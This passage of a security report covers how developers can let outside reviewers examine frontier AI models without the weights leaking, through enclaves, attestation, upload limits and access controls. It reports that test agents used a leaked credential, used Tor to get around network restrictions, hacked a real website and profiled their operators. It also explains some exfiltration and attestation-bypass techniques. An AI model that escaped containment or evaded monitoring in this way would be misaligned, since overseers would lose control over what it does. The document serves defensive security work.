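No developer is known to have a base risk as low as 0.5%, and those at or near SL3 are probably much closer to the ordinary developer in the table. If a capable state is determined to get the weights, their base risk could be well above 10%. At a base risk of 30%, reviewers who use the model on the developer's servers with $r = 0.1\%$ would account for only about 0.2% of the total. Their share would rise if governments took charge of security and this lowered the base risk. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*,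 Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and not a private business decision.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

A shared flaw can open both routes at once, so theft through reviewers and theft by other means are probably not independent, and the formula then overstates the reviewers' contribution. The added exposure is $r$ minus the probability that both thefts succeed in the same year. With $b = 10\%$ and $r = 3\%$, it ranges from zero, if theft through a reviewer happens only in years when the weights would have been stolen anyway, to 3 percentage points, if the two never happen in the same year. The formula assumes independence and gives 2.7 points, so for a given $r$ it is close to the worst case.

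A more serious problem is that a thief can use material from a reviewer to attack the developer directly. Suppose reviewers of an ordinary developer's security hold its security plans, and the chance of those plans leaking and helping a thief raises $b$ from 10% to 11%. With $r$ still at 0.1%, the reviewers now add about 1.1 points instead of 0.09, and their share goes from 0.9% to nearly 10%. RAND gives a real example of such an indirect attack, the Chinese theft of security-clearance records on millions of people from the US government's personnel office. The attackers got in with a login stolen from a subcontractor.

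Thieves may also single out reviewers as the weaker target, in which case $r$ would rise as $b$ falls. If the very secure developer's attackers turned to its reviewers and pushed $r$ from 0.1% to 1%, the reviewers would account for two thirds of the risk. The developer's total risk would still be only 1.5%, down from 10% before it improved its security. Attacking reviewers who hold no copy of the weights would often be a waste of effort, but any connection between their computers and the systems holding the weights would make them worth attacking. For SL3, RAND wants suppliers to be as secure as the developer, and the same logic applies to reviewers.

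Nobody has measured $r$, and a record without thefts can't give a good estimate soon. As with an unbroken run of refusals, the evidence accumulates slowly. If reviewers had 100 years of access without a theft, counted across all developers, that would only show with 95% confidence that $r$ was below about 3%, which is consistent with every case in the table. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such years, even if every theft were detected. Paying skilled testers to attack reviewers and then try to get into the developer's systems would be faster, but the result would depend on how closely the testers resembled a foreign intelligence service.

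The formula also leaves out the possibility that a review makes theft less likely. Some of RAND's own measures depend on outsiders. SL2 includes external security reviews, and SL3 includes attacks by an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code. If a review lowers the base risk, it pays for the exposure it adds once the reduction reaches

$$\frac{r(1-b)}{1-r}.$$

The ordinary developer with reviewers on its own servers would need to cut its existing risk by 0.09 points, or less than 1%, to offset the risk the reviewers add. If it gave them copies instead, it would need a cut of about 2.8 points. A review can provide this offset only if it covers security or the monitoring of internal systems, as METR's exercise at Anthropic did. Testing whether a model can help with biology would not make the weights harder to steal.

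### Why breach statistics from other industries help little

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, one of the best-known annual counts, found that a third party was involved in 30% of 12,195 confirmed breaches, twice the share of the year before. That figure is almost certainly much too high to use in place of the invented values for the reviewers' share of weight-theft risk.

Verizon's third-party category includes software makers whose products had flaws and companies that host other firms' data. A developer has many such suppliers and only a few reviewers. If 200 outside organisations contributed equally to that 30% and five of them were reviewers, the reviewers would account for 0.75%. Actual contributions would be unequal, because a cloud provider that stores the weights poses a far greater risk than a non-profit that sends the model test questions.

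Many thefts through suppliers succeed because the supplier has its own copy of the customer records. Most reviewers have no copy of the weights, so the general figure is less relevant to them. Verizon also counts a breach as involving a third party whether or not the attacker could have succeeded without one, whereas the added exposure includes only thefts that would not otherwise have happened.

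Like the record of AI incidents, the data don't include unnoticed breaches, which matter most for state espionage. Still, the increase from 15% to 30% is mild evidence that attackers are finding suppliers a good way in. That supports the worry about thieves singling out reviewers, but it doesn't provide a value for $r$.

### Losses other than the weights

Reviewers who add almost nothing to the risk of weight theft may still account for a large share of a developer's other risks. One such risk is a leak of unpublished review results, such as a list of prompts that get past the safeguards. If few employees see the list and the developer guards it well, the base risk might be 2% a year. The reviewers wrote the list and keep drafts on their own computers, so the risk through them might be 5%, which makes their share 71% under the formula. These figures are also invented, but METR's stray transcripts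 show that reviewers can lose this sort of material without any weights being at risk.

Reviewers' share of the risk that unsafeguarded models will be misused depends on who else has access to them. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic mistakenly let workers at its data vendors use its models without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people, vetted only by the vendors, had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what the filters would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A few dozen reviewers with the same filters off would have been a tiny part of the risk during those months, but they are a much larger part of whatever risk remains now that Anthropic has closed the gap.

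The leak of Mythos Preview in April probably belongs in the base risk as well. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic says the contractors who got hold of an access key worked for data-labelling vendors. Earlier press reports instead described a contractor who evaluated the company's models. Either way, nobody took any weights.

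The reviewers' share of the risk is less obvious for distillation. Anthropic counts an attempt as successful if the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and gets a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology from them. To prevent this, the company gives customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Some reviewers see the full text because they need it to check whether a model is hiding something, so each of their transcripts is more useful to a rival than a customer's. A reviewer that runs thousands of long tests could collect enough to be useful. But the six companies in the US advisory seem to have got a lot of data from ordinary accounts, so reviewers are unlikely to be the main source unless developers get much better at stopping distillation by customers.

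Training methods may be the hardest material to protect from reviewers who work inside the company. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the earlier framework to these methods and finds 44 attack vectors. It notes that someone can pass on certain insights in a brief conversation or pick them up from a screen. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers doesn't prevent this. Hundreds of employees may know the same methods, though, so the reviewers' share of the risk at any one developer could be small.

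## Letting reviewers examine a model without holding a copy

In the illustrative cases above, a thief was thirty times as likely to get the weights through a reviewer who held a copy as through one who used the model on the developer's servers. But a reviewer with an ordinary account on those servers sees too little to settle a claim about deception or an ability close to a threshold. Developers can show reviewers more without moving the weights. They can provide a restricted interface, have staff run the reviewer's code, set up terminals on their own premises, or let reviewers work remotely inside hardware whose contents the machine's operator cannot see.

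*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that could exist and what companies have put in place.

### A restricted interface to a hosted model

The developer runs the model and gives the reviewer an account with a few functions that customers don't have. The reviewer sends prompts and settings, such as a request to turn off a filter, and gets back answers and perhaps log-probabilities or selected activations.

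The developer has to trust the reviewer with the model's answers, which may be dangerous if the model has no safeguards. The reviewer has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one under review. The developer also receives the test questions in plain text, so the reviewer has to trust that nobody will train on them. Such training can happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

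An interface can also return more than its designers intended. To choose its next word, a language model multiplies an internal vector $h$ of $d$ numbers by a fixed matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $V$ words in its vocabulary. The result,

$$z = Wh,$$

is a list of $V$ scores, which the model turns into probabilities. Suppose $V$ is 100,000 and $d$ is 5,000. Whatever the prompts, all the lists of scores lie in a space of only 5,000 dimensions. A reviewer who collects a few more than 5,000 full lists can count how many are independent, which gives the model's width, and can recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates. That is a real leak of the architecture, but $W$ would hold only 500 million numbers, or 0.05% of a model with a trillion.

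Deeper extraction is possible in theory. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-$K$ Censored API Access* (2026) cites proofs that, for some classes of model, a learner who sees full lists of scores can copy the model efficiently. Returning only the highest few scores makes this harder but does little against distillation, because a model's written answers transfer its abilities better than its scores do.

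### Staff who run the reviewer's code

A developer can instead take the reviewer's program, read it and run it. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the French video platform Dailymotion, using tools from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying private data. The researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's recommendation algorithm favoured suggestive videos. Dailymotion put its data on a secure server and gave them mock data to use in writing their program. They submitted the program with an explanation of their question, and Dailymotion approved it and let it run. The researchers learned that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify such videos, without seeing the real data.

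This arrangement can let reviewers examine a language model in more depth than a fixed list of functions would, because a program can compute on anything the developer lets it access, including activations. But each new idea needs another program and another approval. That is fine for a planned measurement but very awkward for someone trying to break a safety filter, who has to adapt to every answer.

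The developer's security depends on how well its staff read the code. A program that reports 1,000 averages to 15 decimal places could hide about four kilobytes of text, or a page or two, in the last ten places of each average. Rounding the results before release prevents this.

A reviewer without a copy of the model is in a weaker position. In the deployments that Beers and Toner describe, the model's owner could refuse any question. A dishonest owner could also run the program on a different model or delete inconvenient logs beforehand. Beers and Toner list protection against both as future work.

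### Terminals on the developer's premises

On site, a reviewer can explore a model's internals interactively on a developer-owned machine with no open connection to the outside. Test files are scanned before they are loaded. The only information that leaves is what the developer's staff release and what the reviewer remembers. Charnock and colleagues list supporting measures from other industries, such as document rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices.

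Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible at the time. They therefore mapped the threats to remote evaluation and proposed protected hardware, restricted interfaces and bandwidth limits. OpenAI's pilot, in which reviewers use company devices, suggests at least a small programme of embedded work is now feasible.

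Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes a layout that would suit outside reviewers. An inner data centre holds the weights, an intermediate one next to it holds the machines of approved researchers, and an outer one handles traffic with the rest of the world. The operator limits how much data can cross each boundary. Much research never needs to send data beyond the local network, so a reviewer could work through large volumes of activations in the intermediate data centre without the operator raising the limit on data sent outside.

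Reviewers can get around all these limits for short material by photographing the screen with a phone. If the terminal has an employee's permissions, a reviewer recruited by an adversary has the same opportunities as an employee. Reviewers also have to trust that the terminal shows the real system, and they can't keep their tests secret, because the developer can record everything typed on its own machine. A government tester with classified questions about weapons may therefore be unable to work this way.

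### Remote work inside a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can hide the reviewer's tests from the developer and the weights from the reviewer. Anthropic, in a paper on using enclaves to run models, lists what the hardware provides. Even the operating system cannot read the enclave's memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. This proof, called attestation, works in steps:

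1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's signature.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before passing control to it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
3. The chip signs the hashes, along with a fresh encryption key and a random number from the reviewer, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.
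4. The reviewer compares the hashes with those of software they trust, which they or someone else can rebuild from published source code.
5. If everything matches, the reviewer sends the tests through a channel that only this enclave can decrypt. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

Only the result that both sides agreed on should then leave the machine. Both sides still have to trust the chip maker, whose lowest-level software is closed, and assume that it is not colluding with whoever runs the machine. They also have to trust the programs they approve, because the hardware does not stop an approved program from sending the weights out.

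*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined piloted this approach with the UK institute and Anthropic in 2024. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Each organisation kept its asset on its own server, next to a mock version. A researcher wrote the evaluation against the mock versions and submitted it with rules for its inputs, its outputs and how it would run. Staff at both organisations read and signed the code without seeing each other's data. The real assets then travelled over encrypted channels to an enclave in Microsoft's Azure cloud, built from an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 chip. The code ran, the result went to the researcher alone, and the enclave shut down.

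With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and enforce the agreement, but it involved no real secrets. It also left the model's architecture fully visible to the researcher, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code.

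In August 2026 Google DeepMind let outside testers run confidential prompts on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The first tester was AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works. It used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, written for MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own prompts about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

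The technical report acknowledges several gaps. The full design lets either side hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions that cannot send data out. Gemini's code relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so nobody could check all of it, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders also could not reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

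The company that AVERI needed protection from owned the model and the cloud, supplied code that nobody outside had inspected, and checked the certificate. The pilot is good evidence that companies will put real secrets into an enclave, but much weaker evidence that a reviewer who distrusts the developer can rely on one.

Cost is becoming a smaller obstacle. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an Amazon enclave that had no GPU. They paid $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with $2.61 on a similar machine without the enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run, mostly because ordinary processors are slow at this work. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed version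 on the GPU, which could also read longer inputs, scored 58.9%. A review of a compressed model might miss a dangerous ability that the original has. GPU enclaves largely remove both problems for models that fit on them, and Trask, Messing and colleagues put their computing overhead below 5%.

### An enclave that shows a model's internals

AVERI's test in the Google enclave was black-box, so the enclave kept the questions secret but did not let the reviewer see any deeper. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, proposes an architecture for what it terms de facto glass-box evaluation. It has three parts: an enclave, a standard interface that exposes signals from inside the model without its raw parameters, and a controlled exit for data. A check for sandbagging might go like this:

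1. Both sides check the attestation, and the developer loads the encrypted weights.
2. The reviewer sends in prompts and a program. The program cannot open the weights file. It can only call the interface, for example to ask for the activations at the fortieth layer.
3. The program uses those activations, still inside the enclave, to train a probe that tells deliberate failures from honest ones.
4. The program passes its result, perhaps a table of scores, to the exit stage. That stage checks the size and type of the result against the agreed rules, logs it and releases it.

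The reviewer can then use white-box methods and take away a table instead of a copy of the model. The paper sets out a formal threat model and three ways of deploying the system, which differ in whom each party has to trust. It describes the enclave technology as ready for production and the interface as a concrete design that still has to be built and tested. It recommends a pilot facility with a limited scope.

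A demonstration from June 2026 goes part of the way. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe how Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, used enclaves from Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's company. This is a vendor's account of its own product. Pour Demain's design, which closely resembles the ICML one, lets a reviewer record activations, alter them to see how behaviour changes, trace which specialised parts of the model handle each word, and calculate how the output would shift if the input changed.

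The team ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 chips, using a tool from the UK institute that copies activations out of the model as it runs. The vendor reports that the enclave made this 33–38% slower, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Normally, a GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations for each word it generates, but the tool cannot copy activations out during a replay. The GPU therefore has to take instructions from the main processor one at a time, and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange.

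The vendor's percentages leave out the slowdown from using the slow mode. In one set of timings, the job took 0.445 seconds in the fast mode without an enclave and 2.168 seconds with the enclave and the tool running, nearly five times as long. That is still fast enough for a review that runs a few thousand prompts. The test used GLM-5.1, an openly available model, so it measured speed and feasibility and put no secrets at risk. The largest frontier models need many connected machines, and Trask, Messing and colleagues describe protected clusters of that size as the next milestone.

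### How much can leave

The controlled exit matters because the interface alone does not protect the weights. If one step in a model multiplies a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers by a matrix $M$ to give $y = Mx$, anyone with $d$ independent pairs of $x$ and $y$ can solve for $M$. A program that can read activations before and after every step could therefore rebuild much of the model inside the enclave, and only the controlled exit would stop it from taking the result out.

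A limit on volume gives a bound that does not depend on how ingenious the reviewer is. Let $W$ now stand for all the weights, $Y$ for everything that leaves, and $C$ for the most bits allowed out. Then

$$I(W;Y) \le H(Y) \le C,$$

where $I(W;Y)$ is the information that $Y$ carries about the weights and $H(Y)$ is the information in $Y$ altogether. A reviewer who receives $C$ bits can learn at most $C$ bits about the weights, whether they come as raw numbers, activations or digits hidden in a table. $C$ has to include side channels, such as patterns in the timing of messages.

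Model weights are so large that a modest limit on outgoing data protects them. Sending two terabytes of weights at 10 megabits a second, slower than many home connections, takes 18.5 days. At 10 megabytes a day, it takes about 550 years. The sizes of the other items below are illustrative.

| Material | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 10 megabytes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 terabytes | 18.5 days | About 550 years |
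| Weights compressed to a quarter | 500 gigabytes | 4.6 days | About 137 years |
| 10,000 short transcripts | 50 megabytes | 40 seconds | 5 days |
| Written description of a training method | 50 kilobytes | Under a second | 0.5% of one day's allowance |
| A prompt that defeats a filter | 2 kilobytes | Under a second | 0.02% of one day's allowance |

A link limited to 10 megabits a second would not protect the weights during a review of 20 business days, or about four weeks. If each reviewer were limited to 10 megabytes a day, one reviewer could take out 280 megabytes in that time, or 0.014% of the file. Even ten reviewers working together would need about 55 years to take out the whole file.

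The daily limit on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a short secret. A training method or a known weakness would use only a fraction of a day's allowance, as would a result the reviewer is supposed to take away. The limit also doesn't stop distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as potentially successful at about 10,000 transcripts, and that many could leave within a week if they were short. To guard against these losses, the developer has to control what the reviewer can see and who reads the output before release, and rely on vetting and contracts for the rest.

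A tight limit also means the reviewer has to analyse activations inside and export the findings. If a model's internal vectors have 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, the activations of one layer take 20 kilobytes per token, so a limit of 10 megabytes a day would cover only 500 tokens. The restriction is tolerable because 10 megabytes is enough for roughly 3,000 pages of text.

Redwood Research proposed upload limits for servers that answer customers, which are much harder to protect this way than a review facility. The most powerful models may generate about as many words over their lifetimes as they have parameters, so the limit has to be generous, and Redwood suggests heavily compressing the answers. The post's author, who is not a security expert, gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that a thief would have to enter the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful line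 of defence. Upload limits should be considerably more likely to work in a review facility, which has only a few users and no customers waiting.

The network exit for a model under test has to restrict where data can go as well as how much can leave, ideally allowing only a single address where a person or program inspects what arrives. Volume limits alone do not contain the model. For example, the malicious package that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's tests would have fitted easily into a small daily allowance.

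### When the hardware fails

Researchers have repeatedly broken this kind of isolation. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory chips to record the encrypted traffic. Some data takes only a few possible values, so the team could build a dictionary matching the encrypted forms to the originals and work out secret keys. SecurityWeek reports that the attack works against Intel's and AMD's enclaves and also yields attestation keys that undermine NVIDIA's protection for GPUs. With such a key, an attacker can run an AI workload outside any enclave and still pass the attestation check.

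The attack needs physical access to the machine. Intel (2025) replied that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. This gives reviewers little reassurance, because people usually use an enclave when they don't trust whoever has the machine. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes enclaves as a promise to protect data from that party.

The risk from physical attacks depends on where the machine is. If it is in the developer's own building, a physical attack adds little to the risk of weight theft, since a thief who gets that far could also attack the developer's other servers. The risk is instead to the reviewer, because the developer could read the tests or forge the result. If the machine is in someone else's data centre, a bribed technician there could try to steal the weights. A developer worried about theft should therefore keep the machine on its own premises. It should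 also accept attestation only from machines whose location it knows, because an attacker could otherwise use a key from one broken machine to pass off an unprotected computer as an enclave.

Schnabl and colleagues point out that running a test on two makes of hardware makes the results harder to forge but the weights and tests more likely to leak. Suppose each make has an independent 5% chance of having been broken. If the reviewer accepts only results that match on both, a forger has to break both, which has a probability of $0.05^2 = 0.25\%$. But the weights and tests are then on both, and the chance that they leak from at least one is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 9.8%.

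The ICML paper treats the technology as production-ready, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts enclave evaluations one to four years away. The latter also says that it is unclear how well the hardware resists attack and that the evaluations might need new chips. The two assessments concern different opponents. Today's enclaves look good enough to stop a commercial reviewer from copying weights remotely, but they are not good enough to settle a dispute between governments when one of them owns the building where the hardware is kept.

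### Outputs that reveal too much

An enclave also does not protect information contained in legitimate results. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports experiments in which simple probes used only the 20 highest next-word scores, which many commercial interfaces return. The probes could recover information one might expect to stay hidden, including background details, and did better than chance after as few as 100 examples.

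Log-probabilities may expose parts of the model's input. This is a risk mainly when the input contains text the reviewer did not write, such as a secret system prompt or a customer's conversation. The developer can keep such text out of the review or release only aggregate results, which are less precise than log-probabilities.

### Whether the reviewer sees the real model

A developer can deceive a reviewer who sees only what its system shows. It might load a model with extra safety training, leave a hidden filter on, or return edited results. A reviewer using a hosted interface or a terminal has little defence beyond comparing the model's behaviour with that of the released version. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests disguising the comparison by letting the reviewer use an employee's account and watch whether the answers change over time.

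Enclaves offer a stronger answer. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the attestation ties the score to hashes of the weights, test code and test data, and the enclave publishes it in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the weights it has loaded have the same hash, stops if they do not, and can attach proof to each response. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. If the developer has to test a compressed version, another attestation shows that it came from the original, though not that it has the same abilities.

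The scheme works for customers only if the developer serves them from enclaves too. Otherwise, the best alternative is a statistical check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) introduces two methods of estimating how likely it is that the claimed model produced each word of an answer without tampering. The same calculation also helps the developer, because it bounds how much stolen data someone could hide in normal traffic.

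All of this depends on the attestation keys, and TEE.fail showed that someone with physical control of a machine can extract them. A developer that keeps the machine in its own building is in the best position to do this if it is determined to cheat. Reviewers who need to guard against that could ask for a machine in a place neither side controls, or for seals and cameras on the developer's machine. These precautions would be excessive if the only concern were carelessness.

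Even a perfect attestation covers only the model the developer loaded, so it cannot rule out a stronger internal model that the developer left off its inventory.

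## Running the access and closing it

Hosting the model and limiting what can leave protects a weights file of several terabytes. These measures do little to protect a reviewer's login, a folder of transcripts or a list of unfixed weaknesses. The security of these depends on how the developer and the reviewer run the review day to day. Hurel and colleagues have published the most detailed list of controls for this, sorted by the failure each one addresses.

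| Failure | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Enclaves, systems that allow no export, watermarks in outputs | Access limited to the evaluation, logged sessions, staff screening, rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property, duty to destroy data |
| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems, interfaces built for one task, noise added to data | Need-to-know approval, review of query patterns | Ban on logging outputs for distillation, non-compete terms |
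| Jailbreaks | Isolated fine-tuning, limited access to the parts used in safety training | Time limits on attack testing, coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation | Access graded by clearance or scope | Vetting of the reviewer, a set process for disclosing dangerous abilities | Duty to report such abilities within a fixed number of hours, legal protection for good-faith research |
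| Accidental exposure | Software that stops sensitive files from leaving | Security training, a plan for unexpected discoveries | Duty to report incidents, shared security standards |
| Credential compromise | Second proof of identity, hardware keys, least privilege | Training, monitoring for unusual activity | Duty to report breaches, security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular account checks, a checklist for ending access | End dates, a search for dormant accounts |

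Hurel and colleagues make the developer solely responsible for every technical control and for the procedures against capability reconstruction. The developer and the reviewer share responsibility for the contract terms and all other procedures. The reviewer has sole responsibility for nothing, which is odd, since only the reviewer can keep track of its own servers. Shared responsibility can also fail, as the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access showed. For each shared control, the contract should name one person to carry it out and another, at the other organisation, to check it.

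Several of these controls address failures that have already happened. Least privilege could have kept a contractor's login from opening Mythos Preview, a system that didn't allow export would have kept LLaMA's weights off the internet, and automatic expiry could have limited what the thief did with METR's key. Watermarks are weaker because they don't prevent a rival from training a model on a developer's outputs, though they may help the developer recognise such a model.

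The list has no row for model manipulation, although Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. Isolated fine-tuning covers part of this gap. Hurel and colleagues also left misbehaviour by the model itself out of scope, so the best guidance on containing it comes from organisations that test models, especially the UK institute.

### Before the access starts

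The developer first has to find out how secure the reviewer is. A security certificate helps, but METR held one when a thief took its key. A better test is to ask the reviewer to list every place the developer's material will go, including backups, phones, subcontractors and any AI tools that score transcripts. If a reviewer scores one company's transcripts with a rival's model, the rival's servers receive them. A small reviewer that can't produce such a list can still do the work on laptops and storage that the developer supplies.

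The developer then vets each reviewer by name, including a substitute in case someone falls ill. It checks who they are, which other developers they work with and whether they have a financial interest in the outcome. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. It also bars Apollo from accepting payment that depends on the result, or grants or investments outside the evaluation contracts from companies it evaluates. These rules protect a review's independence and also remove a motive for leaking. To keep the developer from using vetting to exclude awkward experts, the contract can require a written security reason for each rejection and let the reviewing organization publish how many people the developer rejected.

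Developers and outside reviewers also need to agree on who reports what, to whom and how fast. The British institute detected its runaway agents on 28 July 2026, and OpenAI learned on 3 August that one of its models was involved. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI about a separate incident, five days after Anthropic had found similar incidents in an environment Irregular built. The institute's delay probably did little damage, because its staff had stopped the runs and cut off internal access to the most capable models within an hour. But a developer that hears nothing for six days can't warn other testers using the same model. In August, OpenAI announced that it would review notification and escalation with outside testers, along with isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

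The contract should separate a first alert from a full account. The alert can go out by phone within an hour for a lost credential, and within 24 hours for a model acting out of bounds, even if nobody yet understands what happened. The full account can take weeks. A reviewer that serves several developers should alert every developer the fault could affect. These time limits are suggestions, because no common standard exists. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international framework for outside access in May 2026. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out plans to help the industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but AISI does not want to impose requirements on developers.

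### While the review runs

Each reviewer needs a personal account. If a team shares one account, the developer can see from the log that someone downloaded 4,000 transcripts at two in the morning, but not who did it, and can't remove one person's access without removing everyone's.

Each reviewer should log in with a hardware key, a small device that signs a one-time challenge tied to the real site's address. A fake login page has a different address, so it gets nothing it can reuse. Hardware keys don't protect the programs that run most tests, which send an API key or a similar string called a token. In August 2025, as Hurel and colleagues recount, Google reported that attackers had stolen tokens from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and had used them to extract large amounts of data.

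*Securing AI testing environments* recommends short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. If a tester logs in with a hardware key each morning and receives a token that lasts 12 hours, a thief who copies the token has at most 12 hours to use it. The thief who had METR's key could use it for three weeks. Short-lived tokens don't give this protection if the test machine renews its own token, because an intruder on that machine can take each new one.

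Under least privilege, only reviewers whose work requires the model get access to it. Someone who scores transcripts has no reason to send prompts to a version without safeguards, and someone who interviews staff may need neither the transcripts nor the model. Each account should also open only the agreed version of the model under review, and only from the agreed machines.

A reviewer with several clients has to keep each client's models separate, as well as the staff and files for each. In the July tests at the institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found and used a GitHub credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Testers can prevent this by running each developer's models on fresh machines with new accounts, and clearing up what one run leaves behind before the next starts.

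A contained model can still learn a lot about the people testing it. AISI (2026) put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted software. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. User names, file paths and old logs can reveal this kind of information. If a test machine also holds traces of another client's project, the agent may find and include them in its transcript, which then goes to the wrong developer.

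### What the UK institute changed

After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised to make three changes before restarting them. On 1 October 2026 it announced that it had made all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluation work. It called this the first phase and said more work remained.

The first change concerns internet access. AISI wrote in its report on the incident that it was building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges, and that all its other evaluations already had them. So the only tests without these controls were the ones in which agents had orders to attack. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, where before it was the default.

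Tighter controls make the exercise less realistic, since human attackers download tools as they go. Testers can recover most of that realism by copying common tools to a server inside the range in advance. They can also give simulated targets names that cannot exist outside the range, using endings such as ".test" that the internet's naming rules reserve for this purpose. In one of Irregular's tests, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into the real one.

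The second change is to monitor each test as it runs, with the ability to flag or block actions. In July the alarm went off because one of the agents used Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had used ordinary connections, the alarm might well have come later or not at all. A monitor that reads the agent's commands doesn't depend on the agent happening to use Tor.

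Third, the institute changed how it designs tests. Staff now assume that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and they limit in advance how far it could get. They also check that each task is correctly specified and that the agent can solve it by the intended route, because some of the July agents had wrongly concluded that they couldn't.

These are the right changes for what went wrong, and other testers can copy them. The evidence that they work is still thin, since it comes from the institute itself and only a few weeks of testing had passed by early December. Rehearsing the emergency shutdown, a step included in *Securing AI testing environments*, would give better evidence. Staff trigger a false alarm during a real run and time how long it takes to isolate the machine.

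### Ending the access

Reviewers' accounts should expire automatically at a set time. Five accounts open for a four-week review add up to 140 account-days. Leaving them open for another year adds 1,825 more, about 13 times as many, with no reviewer using the accounts who might notice something odd. Hurel and colleagues rate this danger highest where the reviewer could change the model's internals or reach the computers that run it, and they warn that access to those computers is the hardest to detect and revoke.

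When the review ends, the developer has to close the reviewers' accounts, end open sessions, revoke tokens, remove the reviewers' keys from servers and change any shared passwords. If the reviewers fine-tuned a copy of the model, the developer has to delete it. A forgotten copy with its refusal training removed is dangerous even after every reviewer account is closed. Somebody outside the project then tries each old login and key to confirm that the system rejects it.

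Checking that transcripts have been destroyed is much harder, because nobody can prove that no copy exists. Reviewers can make it easier by encrypting everything from the first day under a single project key. Destroying that key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable, including those in backups. This does not protect text that somebody pasted into a chat or an e-mail, so the reviewer should also go through the original map of storage places and sign off each one.

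Destroying all the material immediately would be a mistake. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replicating an evaluation can require the exact prompts and scoring rules. Old transcripts can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for, as when Anthropic's staff found the January break-in about seven months late. After the July incident, the British institute began auditing its past evaluations too. A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to delete its working copies soon after the report appears and leave one encrypted set with the developer for a year, while a third party holds the key.

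### Signs that the controls have failed

The most useful warning signs are ones that either side can check in an afternoon.

- Two people use one account. The log may show it logged in from two cities at once, or working for 20 hours without a break.
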